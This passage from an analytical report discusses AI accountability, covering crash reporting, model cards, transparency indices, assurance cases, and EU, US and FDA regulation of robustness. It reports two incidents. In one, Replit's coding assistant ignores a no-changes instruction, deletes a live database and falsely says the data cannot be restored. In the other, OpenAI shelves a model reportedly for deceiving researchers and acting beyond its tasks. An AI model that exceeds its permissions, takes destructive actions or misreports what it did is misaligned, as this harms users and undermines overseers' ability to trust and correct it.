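NHTSA's reporting order works well for the events it covers. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told the agency the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). The child had minor injuries. But the order covers crashes, so companies don't have to report a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from the media, and bus cameras recorded the violations in Austin.

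NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the order also doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far these drive. Without mileage, crash counts can mislead. If company A reports 100 crashes and its cars drove 50 million miles, it had two crashes per million miles. If company B reports only 20 crashes but its cars drove 5 million miles, it had four per million. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so outsiders can calculate its crash rates, but they can't do this for a company that keeps its mileage secret.

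A company may also not know about crashes involving its cars. The order covers driver-assistance systems in privately owned cars too, and a manufacturer has to report a crash only after receiving notice of it. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when NTSB investigators contacted it after a month. Its cars sent the company data for evaluating the system, but not about crashes. A manufacturer that collects less information can therefore appear safer, which reduces its incentive to improve its data collection.

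Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three parts of a crash report: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened. Outsiders need these details to check a robustness claim. For example, they need the version to tell whether a fault came with an update, and the conditions to tell whether the claim applied to the crash. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection but argues that the description of a crash on a public road rarely does.

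### The Replit deletion

AI agents that work for businesses have no comparable public record, and outsiders often learn of a failure only because a customer describes it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding assistant from Replit. He had told the assistant to make no changes without permission, but on the ninth day it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

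Testers could have found beforehand that the assistant sometimes ignored instructions by running it many times on a copy of such a project, as Rabanser and colleagues later did with other agents and tasks. But if it deleted a database in one session out of 5,000, a test of 1,000 sessions would have had an 82% chance of seeing no deletions. At that rate, 100,000 sessions a day would produce an average of 20 deletions.

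Reviewers could have foreseen the danger more easily by checking the assistant's permissions. It could change the live database while developing the application, so a single wrong command could destroy real data. Reviewers didn't need to estimate the probability of that command to see that the assistant shouldn't have been able to run it. Software teams commonly keep development and live databases separate because human programmers make such mistakes too.

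The assistant generated an apology that called its action a "catastrophic error in judgment". This made it easy to blame the software, although it could neither compensate Lemkin nor face consequences. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion "unacceptable", promised a refund and an investigation, and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit would also add a mode in which users could plan with the assistant without letting it change anything.

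Lemkin had chosen to let an experimental tool work on live data, so he may have been partly responsible. But Replit could protect all its customers at once, and it had sold the assistant as suitable for non-programmers. Masad answered after Lemkin had described the deletion to a large audience on social media, and a customer with few followers might have received only the assistant's apology.

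## Documentation and assurance cases

Replit's assistant deleted Lemkin's live database, which he hadn't known it could do. A short document listing the assistant's permissions and known failures could have warned him beforehand, and afterwards he could have held Replit to what it had documented.

A forum can make little use of test results that stay in a developer's files. Developers have two main ways to present them so that outsiders can examine them. A *model card* is a short summary of a model's intended uses and test results. An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

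### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page document with every model they release. Makers of electronic components already published datasheets with test results under different conditions, but machine learning had no such practice, and people often discovered a model's weaknesses only when it failed. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems could not detect her face, and then helped show that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

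A model card has nine sections: details of the model and its version, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The section on factors matters most for robustness. It covers groups of people, instruments such as cameras, and environmental conditions such as lighting. The developers list the factors they think are relevant, then those they tested, and explain any difference. They also state the decision threshold and why they chose it. (In the London mammography trial, this was the number that had gone out of date.)

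The results should cover each factor and combinations of factors. Mitchell and colleagues explain why with a 1976 discrimination case against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women, because it had hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black employees were men who worked in the factory.

One of their two sample cards is for a model that detects smiles in photos of celebrities. When the model labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong most often for older men. The card lists age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as potentially relevant, but gives results only for age and gender, because the public dataset had no labels for the rest. A reader can therefore see that no test supports using the model with a different camera.

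The other card compares two versions of a model that detects abusive comments. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. A card for one version would mislead users of the other, so developers have to update the card with each release.

Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They also hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to seek a remedy. *“Model Cards for Model Reporting” in 2024* (2024) repeats a concern that cards may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. A patient or loan applicant may not know which model produced the decision, and so can't look up its card.

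### What developers write down

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models, and it encourages them to add model cards. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models on the site as of 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The team used a program that identified the sections of each card by keywords. It found a section on training in 74.3% of cards, one on limitations in 17.4% and one on evaluation in 15.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% had one on evaluation. The program found actual results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, which would be about 4% of all cards. It analysed sentences, so it may have missed results that appeared only in a table. The results it found were mostly averages over a whole test set, without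 the breakdown by group and condition that model cards were supposed to provide.

A typical card was therefore more useful for repeating the training than for judging the model. One reason may be the effort that documentation takes. Only 2% of cards had a section on environmental impact, and software had generated about 85% of those sections. More developers might publish results by group if their tools produced them automatically too.

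Liang and colleagues also tested whether more detailed cards increase downloads. One of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had short cards or none, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. In the second batch of 16, they rose by 29%, with no significant change in the comparison group. The evidence for an effect is therefore weak. The team suggests that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the holiday fell within three weeks of both batches, and the comparison models went through it too.

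Downloads are also a poor measure of how well a model card works, because a good card can reduce them. If a card states that a model fails on blurred photos, some people who need a model for blurred photos should decide against using it.

These figures are now four years old. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that, of 100 cards on Hugging Face, more than 90% covered evaluation metrics and roughly 60% covered uses for which the model was unsuitable. The two studies selected and scored cards differently, so the higher figures don't necessarily show great progress since 2022. Safety-related information was often missing. For example, only about 20% of the cards discussed whether people can interpret how the model reaches its output.

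### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The largest AI companies publish more than a short card, and since 2023 researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 companies and each one's flagship model, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators, on topics ranging from training data to whistleblower protection. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the team compiled the other six from public information. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

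The average final score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. On the indicators most relevant to robustness, companies publish results more readily than the means to check them.

| What the company discloses | Companies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, on release | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |
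| Results of risk tests, on release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Outside parties hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Thresholds at which it considers a risk too high | 7 |

Overlap between the test and the training data matters because a model may have memorized the answers to questions it was trained on. Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of new questions and every question from its training data. If a quarter of the test questions were in that data, it scores 70%. The company can truthfully publish that score, but a customer who asks new questions will get correct answers to only 60% of them.

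Wan and colleagues also found that no company published detailed usage statistics for its flagship model. Without those statistics, outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from a list of reported failures, just as they can't calculate a crash rate for driverless cars whose mileage is secret.

The average score was 58 in 2024, but much of the fall since then may come from changes in the scoring. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several of the others stricter. In 2024, every company in the index had also submitted its own report. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions the new criteria when it gives the two averages. But some of the decline is real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

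The index measures disclosure, not quality, so a company that publishes bad test results gets the same point as one that publishes good results. Every indicator counts equally, so a company can make up for saying nothing about overlap between its training and test data by disclosing how much water its data centres used. A forum interested in robustness should look at the individual indicators and ignore the total.

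### Assurance cases

An assurance case must explain why the evidence about a model makes it good enough for a particular setting, such as a specific hospital. A model card can omit this explanation even if it contains many correct numbers. Safety engineers have long written assurance cases, usually called *safety cases*, for complex systems that could kill people.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, adapts assurance cases to machine learning. In AMLAS, a *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the component meets its safety requirements". The *context* describes the system and the environment to which the claim applies. The *evidence* consists of test results, proofs and records. The *argument* links the evidence to the claim, usually by dividing the claim into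 smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. The people who write a case also have to record their assumptions and justify their choices. They draw all this as a diagram, so a reviewer can follow any branch from the main claim down to a particular test.

The method has six stages, and their example of a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing shows how they work.

1. The engineers decide what the car needs from the component. At 50 metres from the crossing, it must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions.
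2. They translate this into requirements that somebody can measure. For example, the component must detect a person with an accuracy of at least 0.93. AMLAS always demands requirements for robustness too, here that the component works in a defined range of lighting and whatever the person's pose.
3. They specify and collect the data. To cover the range of lighting, they need images from all times of day, including streets lit only by headlights or street lamps.
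4. The developers train the model and test it on data set aside for their own use.
5. Other people verify the model on data that the developers have never seen, with at least one test or proof for every requirement.
6. The engineers install the model in the car and test the two together. They also monitor whether the assumptions still hold. If the component is only for daylight and the light fades, the car hands control back to a human driver.

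The fourth and fifth stages guard against developers fitting the model to the test, deliberately or not. Hawkins and colleagues want more independence when the stakes are higher, from separate data to a separate team or organisation. They also want proofs stated in terms that matter to users. They write that a guarantee that a label will survive a tiny change in pixel values is little evidence of how the system will perform in rain.

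Writing out the argument lets a reviewer challenge its assumptions. In another of their examples, a model is right in 80% of video frames, and the car compensates by taking a majority vote over several frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. But consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so if the model misses a pedestrian in fog in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next. This problem would be hard to notice in a report that gave only the 94% figure. An assurance case should state the assumption that errors in successive frames are independent, so that a reviewer can ask for the evidence.

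AMLAS also has limits. It covers only the machine learning component and assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct. It doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so someone has to decide that separately, for example by comparing the system with the one it replaces. It doesn't develop the argument that the test environment resembles the real one, although much depends on that argument. It was written mainly for models that learn a fixed task from labelled examples, so it is a poor fit for a chatbot or an agent that people can use for almost anything.

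Building a safety case takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a complete safety case for a component that detects pedestrians for an emergency brake, and lists 34 separate pieces of evidence that the process produces. The paper shows that engineers can carry out the full process for a single component.

### Do assurance cases find faults?

Critics of assurance cases usually say that they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team that must argue that its system is safe will collect successful tests and may not think of the test that would fail. A long, well-organised document can then persuade a regulator who has no time to read all of it.

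In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

Defenders can reply that engineers have this bias with or without an assurance case, and that the case at least exposes their reasoning to people who don't share the bias. AMLAS includes steps to counter it. The verifiers have to examine cases that are borderline or known to cause problems, and the engineers keep a log of the errors they expect from the model and how the system should respond to each. A company could go further and pay a second team to argue that the system is unsafe.

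This reply is convincing only if the critics are independent and somebody has to answer them. Even that may not be enough, since the Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser. There is also little experimental evidence on whether assurance cases help reviewers find faults. An experiment could plant known faults in several systems, give some reviewers the assurance case and others only the underlying test results, and count the faults each group found. Until somebody has done this on a reasonable scale, the argument for assurance cases rests mostly on the plausible idea that written assumptions are easier to challenge than unwritten ones.

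### An illustration: "robust to different hospitals"

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible pneumonia on chest X-rays and advertises it as "robust to different hospitals". This example and its numbers are invented. The claim is almost impossible to disprove because it includes no tolerance. The company can rewrite it to include the four parts of a robustness claim and a minimum level.

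| Part | Rewritten claim for version 3.2 |
|---|---|
| Target | The share of pneumonias that the software flags, at a threshold fixed in advance |
| Modifier | A move from the three hospitals that supplied the training data to another hospital |
| Domain | Adult emergency patients in English hospitals that use X-ray machines of types A, B or C |
| Tolerance | At most five percentage points below the 90% measured at the first three hospitals |
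| Minimum level | At least 80% for each sex, each of four age groups and each type of machine |

The tolerance applies to each hospital as a whole, so every hospital must reach 85%. The minimum level protects groups whose poor results could be hidden by the hospital's average. The company also needs a limit on false alarms, because software could find every case of pneumonia by flagging every patient.

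Readers can see from the rewritten claim that it does not cover children or portable X-ray machines. A hospital that uses the software for either can't rely on the claim, and a buyer should ask why the company left them out.

For evidence, the company could test the software on past patients at five hospitals that had no part in its development. At a hospital with 400 pneumonias, the software would have to flag about 353 of them (88%) before the company could be 95% confident that the true detection rate there is at least 85%. If the true rate is 90%, the software will pass this test about nine times in ten. But results from five hospitals can't prove a claim about every hospital in England, so each new hospital would also run the software silently for three months before doctors see its flags. Small hospitals could pool their results with those of similar hospitals.

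Someone also has to answer for the result. The contract could require the company's medical director to explain the figures to the hospital's patient safety committee every three months. Radiologists would produce the figures by rereading a random sample of the X-rays that the software had cleared.

The contract would also specify the response to a low detection rate. If the rate falls below 85%, the medical director has two weeks to explain why, and a second radiologist reads every cleared X-ray in the meantime. The committee can end the contract if the explanation is poor. If the rate falls below 80% for any listed group, the hospital stops using the software for that group, and the company must inform all its other customers. For small groups, the contract should state how many cases are needed before the hospital acts on a low figure.

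All of this would fit on two pages. Choosing the numbers is the difficult part, because a minimum of 80% means accepting that the software will miss up to one pneumonia in five. Doctors and patients should have a say in that choice, and the company should have to explain why it didn't choose 85%.

### Who checks the documents

A developer can have its own staff check its claims. Raji, Smart and colleagues proposed a procedure for such internal audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). The auditors define the audit's scope, find out who made which decisions, collect documents such as model cards, test the system, and then weigh the risks before release. Scaramuzza says the aim is to keep AI systems in line with ethical expectations and standards.

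Internal auditors can see the code, the training data and the failed experiments, and they can object before the system harms anyone. But their jobs depend on the company they are judging, and the company can keep their findings secret. They are a forum in Bovens's sense only if the product's managers have to answer their questions and may face consequences, such as a delayed release.

Outside auditors are more independent, but they see only what the company lets them see. If they get no more access than an ordinary customer, they can find failures but may not be able to trace the cause. The company also usually chooses and pays them. Naming the auditors helps, because others can then ask them what they tested and what they were not allowed to test. Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba were among the companies in the 2025 index that did not name the parties they had hired to evaluate risks.

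When they release a model, many AI companies also publish a *system card*, a longer document that covers safety tests and safeguards as well as the model itself. Anyone can compare the company's results with their own experience of the product. But the company writes the card, and nobody else can repeat its tests exactly without the code and prompts. The product may also change after publication. Wan and colleagues found that six of the 13 companies disclosed no procedure for numbering and retiring versions, which makes it hard for customers to tell whether the published results apply to the model they are using.

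### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

A standard has more force if the company's own decision to release a model depends on it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned an October launch. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cites The New York Times for a similar account.

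People had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, so cancelling it probably cost OpenAI money. That makes the cancellation better evidence than a promise in a policy document. Outsiders could verify that the company had announced the decision and that the model did not go on sale in October.

Outsiders could not verify the judgement behind OpenAI's announcement. The statement that a model fell short of a bar doesn't reveal where the bar was, which tests the model failed or by how much. Outsiders could not test the model to find out, because OpenAI had not released it. They also could not tell from the announcement whether earlier models had passed the same tests or had never taken them. A similar question arises whenever a company shelves one model and later releases another, because the later model may behave better or the company may have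 judged it less strictly.

OpenAI was also both the actor and the main forum. It set the standard, ran the tests, judged the result and imposed the consequence. This time it decided against its own commercial interest, but outsiders could not require it to do so again. If the company had published its thresholds beforehand and an outside auditor had confirmed the scores, others could have checked whether it applied the same standard to every model.

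A document by itself proves only that someone made a claim about a particular version of a system on a particular date. Showing that the claim is true requires tests that someone other than its author can examine or repeat. Still, a record of the claim can be valuable in a dispute. If the Post Office had published in 2000 how many false shortfalls it considered acceptable, the subpostmasters could have held it to that number.

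## What the law requires providers to show

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require companies to declare how accurate their high-risk AI systems are and to make them robust. These duties fall mainly on *providers*, the companies that develop a system, or have it developed, and sell it under their own name. Some high-risk systems are regulated products, such as medical devices, or components that keep such products safe. Others help to make decisions in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and pose a significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

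### Article 15

Article 15 of the Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must design a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of all three and to perform "consistently in those respects" throughout its lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). They must declare its level of accuracy and the metrics they used in the instructions for use. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings, especially those caused by contact with people or other systems. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, such as backup plans. If a system continues to learn after release, they must reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs. High-risk systems must also withstand attackers.

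The article doesn't define robustness or set a numerical threshold for it. It calls on the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so the legislators evidently knew that these were missing. A single threshold could hardly have worked, because the same article covers software that ranks job applicants and software that analyzes X-rays. The article leaves at least two of the four parts of a robustness claim, the domain and the tolerance, to the provider or to whoever writes the technical standards.

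It is unclear whether the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's reference to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" covers changes such as a hospital buying a better X-ray machine, which is not an error, a fault or, in the ordinary sense, an inconsistency. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, nevertheless match the legal term "robustness" to what researchers call robustness to distribution shift and noise. That seems right, since a system that fails on new machines isn't performing consistently over its lifecycle.

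Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 15 separates accidents from attacks. Dirt that makes a road sign unreadable to a driverless car is a robustness problem, while someone altering the sign to fool the car is a cybersecurity problem. The distinction is useful when gathering evidence because accidents and attacks call for different tests. But the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 uses "cybersecurity" for protection against both. This is likely to cause confusion, because a certificate under that law counts as proof that a system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them.

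The duty applies to the whole system, but most research tests models. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers should assess each component, including each model, and combine the results. If a system needs five components that fail independently, and each works 99% of the time, all five work at once about 95% of the time. Waymo's driving software and remote staff would probably each have passed a separate test before the San Francisco power cut. Providers therefore also need to test the whole system under heavy load, including any backup, such as Waymo's remote staff.

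Providers choose the accuracy metric themselves. Epic, for example, could have declared an AUC of 0.87 or 0.47 for its old sepsis model. The choice also affects robustness results, because testers often measure robustness as a drop in accuracy. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may look more robust under one metric than under another, and want the technical standards to include guidance on how to choose.

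Article 13 makes the declaration more useful by requiring the instructions to include the level of robustness the provider has tested and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. For example, a provider who knows that the detection rate falls on a certain scanner has to tell the buyer. Providers must also give both the overall accuracy and the accuracy for specific groups of people in the technical documentation, which authorities can demand to see. This would reveal a gap such as 95% against 70%, although the Act doesn't specify how many cases each group needs.

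The word "consistently" has no definition either. In the Princeton study of AI agents, consistency meant getting the same result from the same task under the same conditions, but Article 15 concerns performance over time. Nolte and colleagues consider low variance over time a possible measure, and add that how much variance is acceptable depends on the context. But variance alone doesn't show whether performance is declining. Suppose one system's accuracy over five years is 90%, 88%, 86%, 84% and 82%, and another system has the same five scores in a mixed order. Both have the same variance, but the first is steadily getting worse. To show consistent performance in any useful sense, a provider would need a check for trends as well as a minimum level.

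The clause on feedback loops covers systems that continue to learn after release. A hospital that retrains a fixed model every month can have the same problem, because successful treatment makes the warning signs look harmless in the data. It is debatable whether such a model "continues to learn", since each version stays fixed until the next replaces it. Nolte and colleagues think providers may have to deal with feedback in fixed models too, because it can lower the accuracy that the article's first paragraph requires.

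### How much robustness is enough

"Appropriate" in Article 15(1) and "as resilient as possible" in Article 15(4) seem to set different standards, because a system can be good enough for its job without being as good as possible. Article 9, on risk management, allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable.

Nolte and colleagues treat "appropriate" as the general principle and "as resilient as possible" as its specific meaning for robustness, given the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Providers still have to balance robustness against the Act's other requirements and review the level of robustness regularly, because the state of the art improves.

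This makes the standard stricter for accidents than for attacks, where the article requires only that systems be "resilient". Nolte and colleagues suggest this may be because providers have more control over accidents. That is true of software faults, but a provider has no more control over which X-ray machines a hospital buys than over what an attacker does.

"As possible" could instead be read in light of proportionality, a general principle of EU law under which a burden must not exceed what its purpose requires. It would then mean as far as is reasonable, given what a measure costs and how much harm it prevents. Article 9's mention of an appropriate balance gives this reading some support, but the article also requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as is "technically feasible", which doesn't sound like a test of cost. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has a similar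 duty to reduce risks "as far as possible", which it defines as without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. A manufacturer can therefore refuse a safety measure that would harm patients in some other way, but the definition doesn't mention the manufacturer's expenses.

An invented example shows where the two readings differ. Hospitals that use a provider's pneumonia detection software see 10,000 cases a year, 8,000 at hospitals with familiar X-ray machines and 2,000 at hospitals with other machines. The provider considers three ways to make the software more robust.

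| Option | Detection rate, familiar machines | Detection rate, other machines | Cases missed per year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | 85% | 1,100 | None |
| Training images from more machines | 90% | 87% | 1,060 | €200,000 once |
| A second model to check images from other machines | 90% | 86% | 1,080 | €4 million a year |
| Training that ignores fine detail | 88% | 88% | 1,200 | Negligible |

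Both readings require the provider to use the extra training images, which help the software find 40 more cases a year at little cost. Both also allow the provider to decide against training the software to ignore fine detail. That training would make the detection rate equal on all machines, but the software would miss 100 more cases a year, and according to Nolte and colleagues, the provider may weigh robustness against accuracy.

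The two readings differ over the second model, which finds 20 more cases a year for €200,000 each. On Nolte and colleagues' reading, the provider would apparently have to add it, because doing so is possible and doesn't reduce accuracy, unless second models go beyond the acknowledged state of the art. The balance they describe is between legal requirements, so cost alone would not justify leaving it out. On the proportionality reading, the provider's costs count, so it could refuse, especially if radiologists examine every image anyway and would find most of the 20 cases themselves.

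Neither reading determines whether a detection rate of 87% is enough. If nobody knew how to build software that finds more than 50% of pneumonias on some machine, a system that found 50% would be as resilient as possible. The minimum then has to come from Article 9, under which a provider may not sell a system whose remaining risk is unacceptable. But for most high-risk systems outside regulated products, the provider itself first judges whether the risk is acceptable, and an authority might not examine that judgement until something has gone wrong.

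### The postponement and the missing robustness standard

Providers don't have to meet these requirements yet. The duties for many high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit, and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. The rules for AI in those products may also become lighter. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the Commission must now specify which of the Act's requirements may be limited for them, and under what conditions.

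The delay was partly due to late technical standards. Under the EU's system for product safety, legislators set general requirements and leave the details to private standards organisations, in this case CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. It is then a harmonised standard, and authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this presumption depends on the citation, so publication by CEN and CENELEC isn't enough. Providers may also show compliance in other ways, but then they have to justify their own tests and limits.

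The standards were originally due in April 2025, and the deadline was later moved to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of the first standard in July 2026, and by October it was still the only one. It covers quality management, or how a provider organises its work. A provider could follow good procedures and still sell a system that fails on a new scanner, so this standard can't be used to decide how much robustness is enough.

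The standard on robustness is at a much earlier stage, and sources give different numbers for it. An older list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité has a joint draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, and a robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's supervisory agency for AI, uses the same number. But in July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) listed part 2 as transparency. The committee had evidently divided the work into more parts. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the German standards institute's database, lists robustness as part 5, or EN 18229-5. Both DIN and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* list accuracy as part 4. DIN also still has an entry for part 2 with the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", although its summary describes a standard on transparency.

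Both new projects began on 4 August 2026, and DIN listed no draft for robustness later that month. Drafts on cybersecurity and risk management are further along. The cybersecurity draft was open for public comment from May to July, according to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026). The committee finalised the risk management draft in December 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), but the German comment period started nine months later and runs from September to November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). If robustness takes as long, the standard is unlikely to be ready by December 2027. The committee can reuse its work on the old joint draft, which may save time.

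CEN and CENELEC have also shortened their procedure. If the public enquiry on a draft has a positive outcome, they can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If they do this for a robustness standard, a hospital might point out that the draft ignores changes of scanner and still see the first version published without a correction.

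A general standard may also be of limited help to that hospital. The planned accuracy standard is not specific to any sector, and if the robustness standard isn't either, it can't set a detection rate for pneumonia. It could still require every provider to state a target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance, and give reasons for each, so that authorities would have a definite claim to check.

### Openness in standard-setting

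Standards organisations are private, and outsiders can find out little about who writes the drafts. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The group argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the public should know which experts draft them, who employs those experts and what they discuss in meetings. It also said that a few large companies dominated the work.

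The European Commission replied that it monitors the process closely. Seven of its officials attend the committee's meetings as observers and advisers, but they don't draft the standards. The Commission reviews each standard before citing it, and the European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards. But when the campaign group asked earlier for documents showing the experts' employers, the Commission said it had none.

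The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission's reviews are substantial, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). But she stressed that transparency matters in any procedure that produces rules with a key role in EU law, and she made several suggestions. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that she had asked the Commission to press the standards organisations to be more open.

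Her request is not binding, but it matters for robustness because whoever writes the standard can influence how many failures providers may treat as normal. If a provider's own engineers help draft a generous limit, the provider can later defend itself by saying it followed the standard. Some of those engineers have to take part, since few other people know the technology as well. But patients and regulators can judge a limit better if they know who proposed it and what reasons the committee gave for it.

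### The NIST framework

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 15. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the *AI Risk Management Framework*, which is voluntary, in January 2023. The framework has four functions: govern (assigning responsibility for risks), map (working out where and how people will use the system), measure (testing it) and manage (acting on the results).

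Its definitions, which come from an international standard, are clearer than the EU's. Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Robustness is the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". A provider that claims reliability must therefore specify a period and conditions, and one that claims robustness must specify which circumstances may vary. The definition of robustness includes no tolerance, so read literally it would allow no loss of performance.

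NIST also extends robustness to unexpected settings, where a system should limit harm to people even if it can't do its normal job. For example, a driverless car might stop when it can't interpret its surroundings, as long as stopping doesn't cause other harm, such as blocking an ambulance. Ordinary accuracy tests don't cover this because they measure how often a system is right, not how much harm its errors cause.

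To follow the framework, a company documents how far its results extend beyond the conditions in which it developed the system. The framework doesn't prescribe how much risk to tolerate, so a company can accept a 30% failure rate, record its reasons and still comply. It also gives nobody the job of questioning the company. A customer can change that by writing the framework into a contract, along with a minimum performance level and the right to inspect the tests.

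### Approving changes to a model in advance

Retraining a model to correct one fault may introduce another, as the experiments with random seeds suggest. Regulators could demand a new application for every significant change, as the FDA traditionally did for medical devices. But this makes improving a model slow and expensive, so a manufacturer may leave an outdated version on the market.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve planned changes to medical devices in advance, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices two years later. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* with its device application. The plan describes the intended changes, assesses their benefits and risks, and includes a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the new version and releasing it. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can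 make those changes without applying again. The manufacturer may not release a version under the plan if it fails the protocol's tests, and significant changes outside the plan still need a new application.

The maker of the pneumonia software might use such a plan to add a new type of X-ray machine. It could promise to test each new version on 400 pneumonia cases from hospitals that supplied no training images, and to release only versions that find at least 353 of them. It could also set a minimum detection rate for each age group and a limit on false alarms. The regulator would agree to the domain and the pass mark before anyone knew the results, so the manufacturer couldn't change them after a disappointing test.

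The manufacturer could still try many versions until one passes by luck. A version that finds only 85% of pneumonias has about a 4% chance of finding at least 353 out of 400. If the manufacturer tests 20 such versions, each on new patients, the chance that at least one passes is more than 50%. A good plan limits the number of attempts or requires a second test of any version that passes.

Advance approval covers only the changes that a manufacturer plans to make to its device, so the manufacturer still has to monitor the device in use for other changes, such as a hospital's new scanner or a virus that mutates. The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that continue to learn. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider defined in its documentation before the first assessment don't count as substantial. This gives providers a reason to describe future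 changes precisely, because an unplanned change may take longer.

### What the new liability rules change for an injured person

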